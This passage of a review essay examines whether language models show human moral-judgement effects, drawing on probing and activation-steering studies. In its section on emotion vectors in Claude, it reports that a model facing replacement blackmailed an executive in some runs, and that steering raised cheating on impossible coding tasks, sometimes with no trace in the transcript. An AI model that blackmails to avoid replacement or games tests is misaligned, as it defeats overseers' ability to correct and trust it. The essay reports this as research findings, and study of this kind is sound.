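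That might be enough for a theory of how children learn, since children also grow up among adults who show the asymmetry. But models learn from far more language than children do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need roughly a million years to take in that much, and would have met only about 55 million words by age five. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen (2006) found the side-effect asymmetry in preschool children. A model trained on trillions of words is therefore weak evidence about whether a child could learn the asymmetry from language by that age.

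Linguists have faced the same objection and responded by training models on less text. Millière reviews evidence that models can learn some hierarchical sentence structure from as much language as a child might plausibly hear, and argues that such controlled models are the ones that can inform theories of learning. A similar test of the side-effect asymmetry would train a model on speech addressed to children and perhaps storybooks. Researchers would also have to show that such a small model can follow the story.

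Even if a model learned the asymmetry from a realistic amount of text, that wouldn't show that people learn it the same way. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside models that correctly predict where a character with a false belief will search for an object. The models relied partly on a general mechanism for detecting when a representation doesn't match the current state of the world, though they may also use mechanisms specific to beliefs. A model could therefore give the same answer as a person about a belief, or about the chairman, using a different mechanism.

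### Measuring how much text can explain

Asking how much of the human effect a text-trained model predicts is better than asking whether text is ever enough. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this for beliefs in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using 41 open models and 613 people. In each of 192 passages, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it, either in front of the first character or behind their back. The passage ends just before stating where the first character thinks the object is, or where they look for it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places, so even a base model could do the task by continuing the text.

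Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with about 83% for people. No model fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. People were also more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage said what the character "thinks" than when it said where the character "looks". This effect was smaller, and its size in people was well within the range found across the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could in principle explain the effect of the verb in people, but can't yet explain the effect of the character's knowledge.

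The same approach would work for the side-effect asymmetry. For each story, let s be how much more probable a base model finds "intentionally" than "unintentionally", and let h be 1 for a harmful side effect and 0 for a helpful one. A researcher would then fit people's answers with:

log-odds that a person says "intentional" = β₀ + β₁s + β₂h

If β₂ is close to zero, the model's predictions already account for the difference between harm and help. If it stays large, people respond to something the model didn't extract from its text. Trott and colleagues found the equivalent of a large β₂ in all 41 models.

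A large β₂ could reflect a weak model rather than a limit of text. In the false-belief study, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy, and the best model had only 13 billion parameters. A β₂ of zero would also be ambiguous, because the text might record the verdicts of people whose judgments show the asymmetry. The method measures what text contains, so finding out how the asymmetry got into it would require a different experiment.

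### Which results would bear on the pragmatic account?

Both accounts predict that a model trained on human text will show the asymmetry, so a useful test has to make a change for which they predict different results. The table lists four such changes.

| Change | If the asymmetry comes from implied innocence | If it comes from a moral concept | Tried on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about blame before intention | It shrinks compared with the opposite order | It stays about the same | Only in part |
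| Replace "intentionally" with other verbs | It disappears, or persists if every verb can express criticism | It persists, and reverses for "opposed" | Apparently not |
| Remove the questioner and measure how the model continues a text | It shrinks, unless the model learned the habit from writers | It persists | Apparently not for this effect |
| Remove excuses from the training text | It shrinks | It persists | Apparently not |

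Almeida and colleagues always asked their four models about blame or praise before asking about intention, so we don't know whether this order made the asymmetry smaller. A person who has already condemned the chairman may feel free to answer the next question literally, but a model's own high blame rating could push it towards "intentional".

Sytsma and colleagues' four statements would make a better test. A researcher could measure the probability a model assigns to "he did it intentionally and is to blame" and to "he didn't do it intentionally but is to blame", each in its own conversation. Both statements condemn the chairman equally. If a model has a large E on Knobe's original question but assigns the second statement a higher probability, a good explanation of its asymmetry would be that it avoids answers that seem to excuse the chairman. This test needs no new training and could be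 run on any chatbot in an afternoon.

Replacing "intentionally" with other expressions, such as "in favour of" or "opposed", is just as easy and would show whether a model's asymmetry extends beyond that one word. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models' judgments of a doctor's character depended on whether the doctor reported fraudulent billing or kept silent, much as people's did. But every model rated the doctor as more motivated to help others when the doctor reported the fraud, while people rated that motive the same in both cases. A model could likewise match people on "intentionally" but differ on the other expressions, in which case Pettit and Knobe's account would fit people better than it fits the model.

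With a base model, a researcher can remove the conversation by dropping the question and comparing "intentionally" with "unintentionally" as continuations of the story. Nobody has asked about blame, so there is no questioner to mislead. This test has a weakness peculiar to models, because the people who wrote the training text were addressing readers and may have avoided "unintentionally" for the reason Adams and Steadman give. The model would then reproduce their caution without being in a conversation. If the asymmetry persisted, it would therefore be evidence only against the idea that the test question creates it.

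A researcher could measure the implication directly by telling a model that someone said "the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally" and asking whether that speaker thinks he is to blame. The pragmatic account predicts that, across dozens of models, those that most strongly infer that the speaker thinks he is innocent will also show the largest asymmetry. Larger models might do both simply because they understand more, so the comparison would have to control for size.

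### Changing what the model reads

The most informative experiments would alter the training text, as researchers can't do with the language a child hears. Linguists have already done this to study grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained models on a human-sized amount of text from which they had removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where "a" unusually precedes a plural. Even without examples to copy, the models preferred this word order to scrambled versions of it, apparently because they had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days".

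A study of the side-effect asymmetry could train three models from scratch. The first would be trained on all the text, and the second on the same text without excuses, which are passages where someone tries to escape blame by denying that they acted intentionally. The third, a control, would be trained on the full text minus an equal amount of unrelated text. Suppose E is 0.50 with the full text, 0.48 in the control and 0.20 without excuses. Then 0.28 of the asymmetry would depend on passages that link "not intentionally" with innocence, as the pragmatic account suggests. If E stayed at 0.47 without excuses, the model must have learned the asymmetry from something else.

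Removing all moral evaluation from the text would test whether the asymmetry needs explicit moral language, which matters for the sufficiency argument, but it wouldn't separate the accounts. A model that had never read anyone blame or praise another person should lose the asymmetry whether the asymmetry came from avoiding excuses or from a moral concept.

Filtering moral evaluation out of the training text would also be very hard to do properly. A filter could remove sentences with "blame", "wrong" or "deserves", but "harm", "help", "victim", "rescue" and "pollute" are evaluative too. Keeping those words would leave plenty of moral evaluation in the text, while removing them would leave the model unable to understand the chairman story, so researchers couldn't conclude anything from a missing asymmetry. They would have to check that the filtered model can still distinguish deliberate acts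 from accidents and still predicts that people will avoid polluted rivers.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it was because the models could be small, but small models may be too weak to show the asymmetry. The 41 models in the false-belief study averaged only 56% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and many of them had been trained on far more text than a child hears. A researcher would need to find the smallest model that shows the asymmetry when trained on unfiltered text, then retrain it with excuses removed from the data.

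## What do emotion-linked effects show in a system that may have no feelings?

Adams and Steadman traced the side-effect asymmetry to the way people talk about blame. Other explanations of moral judgement appeal to affect (felt emotion or mood), and these are harder to test on a language model because nobody knows whether a model feels anything. If a model shows an effect that psychologists attribute to feeling, one reader may conclude that the effect never required feeling, and another that the model must have something like feeling.

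### Why psychologists attribute some effects to feeling

Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, most people would divert the trolley but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although either act kills one person to save five. Brain regions associated with emotion were more active when a dilemma involved close, personal harm, such as pushing the stranger. In Greene's dual-process account, personal harm sets off a quick emotional reaction against the act, which competes with slower reasoning about costs and benefits.

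Haidt (2001) gave feeling a larger role. In his social intuitionist model, moral judgements usually begin as fast intuitions that involve emotion, and people reason mostly afterwards, to justify their verdict. One of his arguments is that people often keep condemning a harmless act after they run out of reasons.

Evidence of this kind is indirect. A more convincing test is to cause a feeling unrelated to the act and see whether the verdict changes. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised highly susceptible people to feel a flash of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants judged acts such as bribery more harshly when the story contained their trigger word. Some even found fault with Dan, a student council representative who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students.

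However, the general effect is doubtful. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled about 50 experiments on unrelated disgust and found an average effect of only d = 0.11, which fell to −0.01 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A model that condemned people much more harshly when "disgusted" would therefore not be reproducing an established human effect.

The footbridge contrast has the opposite weakness. People show it reliably, but the emotional explanation is less certain than the effect.

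### Adding an emotion to the story

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) started with 4,678 short descriptions of contested acts from "Am I the Asshole?". GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion to suit each act and wrote a new version of the description with each emotion. For one act, the positive version was "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and the negative version replaced relief with sadness. Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

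The table gives the mean change from the original rating. Large increases and decreases can cancel out in a mean, so the table also gives the typical size of a change in either direction, calculated from the published means and standard deviations as √(mean² + SD²).

| Model | Positive emotion: average | Positive emotion: typical size | Negative emotion: average | Negative emotion: typical size |
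|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | 1.81 | −0.52 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 1.21 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | 1.58 | −1.15 | 2.00 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | 1.58 | +0.15 | 1.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | 1.58 | +0.12 | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | 1.10 | −0.17 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | 0.83 | −0.24 | 0.83 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible to emotion. That fits the averages and holds for Llama on both measures. But a positive emotion changed the larger Qwen model's ratings by as much as the smaller one's. The larger model's average change was lower because more of its changes went in the opposite direction and offset the rest.

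Some emotions consistently went against the trend. Remorse tended to raise acceptability, and relief often lowered it. Without those two, the average change for negative emotions was below zero in all seven models.

A second test used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions. Adding a negative emotion reversed which pair of claims Llama-3.1-8B rated higher in 20% of groups, the highest rate in the test. The rates for GPT-5.1 were 4% and 3%.

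These figures need to be compared with how often the order reverses when the added word carries no emotion, but the study lacks that baseline. The printed formula also counts as reversals both ties and cases where the emotion corrected an order the model originally had wrong.

The rating prompt may also have encouraged the changes. Its instructions were to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added" and to compare each new version with the original. This wording suggests that the emotion should matter, though it doesn't reveal which direction the researchers expected.

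### Is the emotion evidence about the person?

Wheatley and Haidt induced disgust in the people making the judgments, whereas Saim and Jiang attribute the emotion to the person whose act the model judges. That person's emotion can be relevant to the judgment. One of Saim and Jiang's templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. A parent who cuts off a child's internet access out of compassion is probably protecting the child, while one who does it out of anger may be punishing them.

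Suppose a model would rate the act 5 if the parent's motive is protective and 2 if it is vindictive. If p is the probability that the motive is protective, a sensible rating is:

rating = 5p + 2(1 − p)

With no emotion mentioned and p = 0.5, the rating is 3.5. If "out of compassion" raises p to 0.8, the rating becomes 4.4, and if "angrily" lowers it to 0.2, the rating becomes 2.6. These numbers are invented, but the resulting change of 0.9 in each direction is close to the averages for the small models and involves no bias.

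The exceptions fit this explanation well. Remorse suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong, and relief may suggest that they expected trouble. A model that reacted only to whether a word was pleasant would respond to both in the opposite way.

The changes in ratings of claims about what people deserve are harder to defend. Being angry doesn't affect whether you can reasonably expect a birthday dinner, yet anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by about two points. This is better evidence of a bias than the larger study of contested acts.

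Saim and Jiang also report that people don't show these systematic changes, but they asked only four people, too few to show that people in general lack the effect. The four rated 100 of the contested acts, and their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. With negative emotions, the change in each person's average ranged from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.85. Their average rise for positive emotions was slightly larger than GPT-5.1's, and remorse raised acceptability for all four, as it did in most models.

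### Unpleasant experiences that have nothing to do with the case

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, followed the human experiments more closely by presenting the experience as happening to the model making the judgment. They collected 30 short narratives and 30 images, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. They rewrote the narratives to address the model as "you". In one, you are waiting at a train station when a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve. The prompt then continued with "Later" and a moral question.

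In one test, models chose between two actions in 687 scenarios where one was clearly right, such as deciding whether to help a hit-and-run victim. In another, they judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows how the narratives changed the probability that models chose the right action in the first test and answered "wrong" in the second.

| Model | Right choice: no narrative | Neutral | Unpleasant | "Wrong": no narrative | Neutral | Unpleasant |
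|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

Unpleasant narratives made Llama's choices worse by about 30 points, but a neutral narrative made them worse by 21, so most of the drop came simply from adding an irrelevant story. The drop was small for the other three models.

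The verdicts are much stronger evidence that unpleasantness matters. Unpleasant narratives raised the probability of "wrong" by 24 to 53 points compared with neutral ones, and even GPT-4.1 rose by 25. After unpleasant narratives, Gemma called almost everything wrong, so it no longer distinguished much between situations. Research on human disgust has found no similar effect.

The pattern was weaker in longer cases. When the cases were 250 full posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the narratives still changed verdicts, but the direction varied across models. In the choice tests, images had similar effects to narratives, but weaker ones.

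A model doesn't need a mood to produce these results. The prompt describes "you" as judging someone after a bad experience, which is easy to read as an invitation to play a person in a bad mood. When Shaw and colleagues turned on Qwen's reasoning, it generated text speculating that an unpleasant roommate had left the user in a bad mood and considering what such a person would do. Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and made some models more sensitive to that context. This counts against deliberate role-play, although models also follow instructions imperfectly.

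### Prompted disgust and steered disgust

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared two ways of inducing an emotion. They either told the model to pretend to feel it, with examples, or left the prompt alone and steered the model's activations. For steering, they used labelled emotional text to find a direction v that separates an emotion such as disgust from neutral writing, and added it to the hidden state h:

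new h = h + β × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so β sets the strength of the push. They applied the push at two of the later layers of Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely.

Their moral stories included the six from Wheatley and Haidt's main experiment, such as one about a man who eats his dog after a car kills it. Models rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the act was wrong and that it deserved punishment, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a condemnation score. Models also answered separate questions about harm and bad consequences. The researchers presented the answer options in both orders.

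Prompting Qwen3-4B with disgust and steering it toward disgust both raised its condemnation. Stories that the model rated as more harmful still received more condemnation, so disgust did not just make its answers random. But that correlation would also appear if disgust raised every score by the same amount. A story with no wrongdoing, like the one about Dan, would help show whether disgust intensifies moral judgement or just makes the model more willing to agree that something is wrong.

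The two methods differed more clearly in choices about money. When told to feel even mild fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. Stronger steering made it more cautious by degrees. In 50-50 bets, the gain it required rose from about 1 to about 1.5 times the possible loss.

The written reasoning differed too. When a larger Qwen model was told to be afraid and offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it first noted that the user wanted it to pretend, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. The steered version wrote that it was shaking. It also lost track of the question and kept repeating the instructions, so some effects of strong steering may come from confusion. To attribute a change to an emotion such as disgust, researchers need to check that equally strong steering unrelated to emotion doesn't have the same effect.

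Tak and colleagues call these two modes "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking". Prompted disgust is weak evidence about affect because a model can draw on the popular belief that disgusted people judge more harshly, or on the published studies that seemed to confirm it. The near-zero estimate from Landy and Goodwin makes this explanation more plausible because the model's answers fit the belief better than people's behaviour does.

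Steering avoids the explicit instruction, but it doesn't always produce human-like results. In the human studies that Tak and colleagues cite, angry people recommend less welfare assistance than people in a neutral mood, but steering Qwen3-4B towards anger made it recommend more. The direction they label "anger" may partly represent outrage on behalf of the poor, so the label alone doesn't establish that a model has a counterpart of human anger.

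### Emotion representations inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns common in neutral conversations, which left an "emotion vector" for each word.

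The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although only one digit had changed and the user sounded cheerful.

The vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" increase and about 15% with the "hostile" decrease.

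In another test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant who faces replacement and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. In impossible programming tasks, moving from strongly negative to strongly positive steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The steered model could cheat without any emotional language in its transcript, so the vector changed more than the tone.

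These experiments concern the model's own conduct, so they don't show that emotion vectors produce its judgments of other people. The closest evidence is a transcript in which the "angry" vector stayed active while the model considered a request to get more money out of young, low-income gamblers. That activity might have contributed to the model's refusal or simply accompanied it.

The vectors also differ from human moods. They mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors are used for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the current speaker and the other speaker, but neither was specific to the assistant.

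A researcher could improve Saim and Jiang's experiment by removing the relevant emotion vector just before the model answers, while leaving it in place where the model reads about the narrator. If the ratings still changed, the model would probably be using the emotion as information about the narrator. If the change disappeared, a better explanation would be that an emotion had carried over into the model's own reply. The removal would have to leave ratings of emotionless stories unchanged.

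### Does the effect show that feeling is unnecessary?

The models in *CORDA*, like people, treated pulling a lever differently from harming someone directly. Whether those models feel anything is unsettled. If they don't, then a system can draw this kind of distinction without feeling, but people might still draw it because they feel an aversion to close, personal harm.

The training text weakens the argument further. If people condemn pushing someone off a footbridge because the act horrifies them, a model trained on their writing can reproduce the verdict without the horror. Human emotion could then be part of the reason the model shows the effect, even if the model has none, so the model's result doesn't show that the effect would occur without emotion.

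The conclusion that still holds is about what a learner can pick up from text, as with the sufficiency argument about the word "intentionally", whereas Greene and Haidt were explaining how people judge.

### Does the effect show that the model has something like affect?

Emotion-linked effects alone are weak evidence that a language model has feelings, because the model could have learned them from human writing. People condemn disgusting acts as they describe them, and angry characters in novels judge others harshly. A network trained to predict such text would learn to connect emotion with condemnation whether or not it felt anything.

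Internal evidence is better because it shows that something connected with emotion helps produce the behaviour. But a model would also learn to represent emotions from text, since angry and calm customers write different sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that their method could also extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and few people would take a "hunger" vector as a sign that a model is hungry.

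"Something like affect" is also too vague to test as a whole, so the table lists some features of human affect separately, with the evidence on each, mostly from Sonnet 4.5.

| Feature of human affect | Evidence in models |
|---|---|
| Emotions differ mainly in pleasantness and intensity | The emotion vectors differ along similar lines, which correlate with human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66 |
| It changes choices | Steering changes preferences, blackmail and cheating |
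| It can influence people without their mentioning it | "Desperate" steering increased cheating without emotional language |
| It often outlasts its cause | Researchers found no lasting emotional state, though a model can look back at earlier text |
| It belongs to one individual | The same vectors serve for every character |
| It involves the body | Models have no heartbeat or hormones |
| Someone feels it | Unknown |

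Sofroniew and colleagues call the features in the first half of the table "functional emotions" and take no position on subjective experience. That is a reasonable reading of their results. A system might have all of these features without any experience, but the missing features don't prove that a model feels nothing, because researchers disagree about whether feeling requires a body or a lasting state.

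A closer copy of the hypnosis experiment could at least show whether an emotion representation changes verdicts when the story gives no reason for it. A researcher could add a disgust vector only where the model reads the word "often" in the story about Dan, and compare the result with the effects of equally strong vectors for sadness and for something unemotional. The prompt would not include an instruction to act disgusted or any clue that Dan had done something wrong. If only the disgust vector made the model condemn him, role-play and evidence about his character would both be poor explanations. But the effect in people is close to zero, so a large rise in condemnation would make the model look less like them.

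## Do models represent moral features internally, and do they use them?

Steering can test whether a representation of disgust changes a model's verdict. Researchers have used similar methods to test whether models represent moral features such as cruelty and betrayal, and whether those representations affect their answers.

### Reading a feature from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature from a model's activations. To look for Grace's belief, a researcher would run a model on many stories, some about characters who expect to cause harm and some about characters who don't. They would record the activations h at one layer and train the probe to tell the two kinds of story apart:

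P(expects harm) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is again the logistic function. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about what the characters expect. The weights define a direction in the model's activations that researchers can compare with other directions or use to steer the model.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to reach its verdict. The word "poison" must leave some trace in the activations for the model to continue the story sensibly. A probe can detect that trace even if the model doesn't use Grace's belief to judge her.

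Probes may get much of their accuracy from individual words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The probes were already 94% to 100% accurate at the first of a small model's 16 layers, before the model had done much to combine the words into a meaning.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a moral question appealed to a rule or to an act's outcomes. The probe was perfect on questions that followed the training templates, but so were two classifiers that only counted words and phrases. On 32 newly phrased questions, the probe got 19 right, the word counters got 16 and 14, and a hand-written list of keywords got 24. Random guessing would get at least 19 right nearly one time in five, so this result is weak evidence that the probe detected anything beyond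 wording.

### Testing whether the model uses it

To test use, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can add a direction, as Tak and colleagues did with disgust, or delete it. With v as a direction of length 1, the activations after deletion are:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

If deleting the direction for "expects harm" made a model judge accidental and intended poisoning alike, the model was probably using that direction to distinguish them.

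*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a non-moral feature that researchers could read but not control. A readout of a model's activations predicted how settled its next action was, with a correlation of 0.77. But steering produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random direction of equal size. The researchers caution that the representation may still matter, because they may have changed the wrong layers or directions.

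Steering experiments need random directions as a control because almost any direction changes what a model does if it is applied strongly enough. In one experiment in *The Pain Axis* (2026), the model made the choices under study in at most 1.5% of trials without steering, 3% to 16% with a "fear" direction, and 8% to 19% with random directions. The increase under the "fear" direction is therefore not evidence of an effect specific to fear.

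### Why a random direction is not enough

A direction can outperform a random one and still not represent the concept it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They made each vector by taking a model's activations when it was told to apply the framework and subtracting its activations when it was asked only for a decision with reasons. Another model then scored every steered response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework.

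Their test compares the two vectors on the same score:

specificity = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector

They calculate the same difference for the utilitarian score and average the two. Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.30 to 0.50, but the utilitarian vector raises it to 0.49. Nearly all of the increase is then not specific to the Kantian vector.

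The two real vectors had almost the same effects. In three fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, those effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on each score. At the stronger of two settings, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical word for word. Telling the models which framework to use separated the scores by 0.75 to 1 point, so the models could distinguish the frameworks.

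The vectors failed because they mostly encoded the same general request to apply some ethical framework. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished one framework from the other. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so steering vectors can be specific, but researchers have to check whether each one is. For Grace's story, they would compare a "belief" direction with one for a neighbouring feature, such as whether anyone was hurt.

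### Two studies of moral foundations

The most extensive studies of how models represent morality internally use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The theory also predicts that these concerns form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities.

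Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and their fine-tuned versions. They used one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. For each moral foundation, they averaged the model's activations over about 220 vignettes and subtracted the average for breaches of mere social convention. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation scored higher along the resulting direction than non-moral posts.

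The labelled posts scored higher than non-moral ones for all five foundations in all seven base models, so the directions don't depend on fine-tuning. But the separation was modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest directions, a labelled post outscored a non-moral one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fine-tuning strengthened some directions, such as care in Llama-3.1-8B, and weakened others, including all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

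Reblitz-Richardson also found a separate direction for each foundation, but no sign of the two groups. Yu and colleagues stress how well their models' moral geometry matches human judgements, but their detailed results agree with Reblitz-Richardson's on the grouping.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 base models and their fine-tuned versions, from several developers | 3 base models from Ai2 |
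| Foundations | Five | The same five and liberty |
| Material | About 1,100 vignettes, then labelled Reddit posts | 240 pairs of sentences written by a model |
| Baseline | Breaches of convention | A neutral sentence matched to each moral one |
| Measure of closeness | How far apart two kinds of post fall along a direction | The angle between two directions |
| The two predicted groups | Not reproduced | No evidence |

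Of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested, 12 represented fairness as closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups fairness with care. The two exceptions were the base and fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, so fine-tuning doesn't explain the result. Reblitz-Richardson's results show the same pattern. In the smallest model's middle layers, the similarity between directions was 0.29 for fairness and authority and 0.26 for fairness and care, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Loyalty and authority were also unusually close in both studies.

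Neither study is strong evidence that the groups are absent. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10. The absence of these groups also would not make the models unlike people, because the grouping varies between human cultures.

The studies differ on care and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found that these two often clustered together, whereas Yu and colleagues found that both stood apart from the other foundations. The materials are one likely reason. When Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions from 30 published vignettes, the similarity between the new and original directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. Estimates from five vignettes per foundation are noisy, but fine distinctions between foundations can't be trusted if the directions change this much with the examples.

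The choice of baseline matters even more. Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral features, such as tense and topic. The directions' average similarity was 0.01 when each example had its own matched neutral sentence and 0.53 when all the features shared one set of neutral sentences. A shared baseline can therefore make unrelated concepts look related, so the differences between the two studies probably come more from materials and measures than from fine-tuning.

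Yu and colleagues go too far in arguing that separate directions support theories on which human morality has several distinct foundations over theories that reduce it to harm. A model would have to distinguish cruelty from disloyalty to predict text about them even if people condemned both only because they cause harm.

With matched neutral sentences, the directions for the six moral foundations had an average similarity of 0.26, about 20 times that of the non-moral directions. This suggests that the foundations share a representation of moral content. The shared part might instead represent emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be upsetting, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test that possibility.

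### How steering changed the answers

Yu and colleagues then steered all 14 models along the foundation directions and measured how strongly the models endorsed statements on a moral values questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5. The steering strength ranged up to 20% of the typical size of the activations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

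The size of the change varied widely between models. At the strongest steering, the reported slopes imply a rise of about 0.5 points in fine-tuned Mistral, 0.3 in fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 in base Mistral. Scores on exam questions fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked, so steering left their ability to answer such questions largely intact.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and picked the one where the score rose most steeply, among layers where the response was nearly linear. Small pushes often have nearly linear effects, and a random direction would probably raise the score at some layers and lower it at others, so it might pass the same test at one of the dozens of layers. They don't report steering with random directions. They also measure each direction's effect only on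 its own foundation's score, so a "care" direction that made a model endorse every moral statement more strongly would pass too.

A further experiment partly addresses this problem. It used a direction running from authority to care, chose the layer using the first questionnaire, and measured the effect on a different questionnaire about personal values. Pushing towards care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as tradition. On each of six measures, 10 or 11 of the 14 models moved as predicted. A general tendency to agree can't easily explain changes in opposite directions. But some of the six measures are averages that include others, so the six results are not independent. Also, only four models moved as predicted on a question about political views.

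They also steered with narrower features found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each foundation, they combined the ten features closest to its direction. This changed the questionnaire scores more than the original direction did in 17 of 20 comparisons. Some features had plausible meanings, such as physical suffering for care, but others were odd. One "authority" feature responded to job titles containing the word "assistant", and one "fairness" feature responded to discussions of the quality of scientific studies. Such features may be tied to words that often appear near moral topics.

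Reblitz-Richardson deleted and added directions for moral foundations in a 7-billion-parameter base model. Deleting a foundation's direction affected the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others, and adding it had the reverse effect. The comparison between foundations is useful, but the study again lacked a random direction as a control, and the largest effects came from unnaturally strong interventions.

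Shi's experiment is closer to moral judgement because the models classified an act as acceptable or not, and it did include random directions for comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the direction that separates rule questions from outcome questions changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.72 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. So the direction affected verdicts, though each random direction produced over a third of that change. Xu and Sun point out that the study lacks a competing direction. The experiment also concerns how a question is asked, whereas the effects in moral psychology depend on what happens in the story.

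### Which of the three effects have internal evidence?

The side-effect asymmetry is the tendency to judge that a chairman who knowingly causes a side effect did so intentionally if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* used activation patching to remove this asymmetry from fine-tuned models, but didn't identify a representation of the chairman's attitude or of harm.

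Comparable evidence for omission bias is hard to find. Lee and colleagues leave the internal causes of the bias to future work. A researcher could start with their paired stories about the injured deer and use a probe to look for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes acting from letting something happen. They would also need stories in which "yes" meant inaction, because otherwise the probe might only detect that the model is preparing to answer "no".

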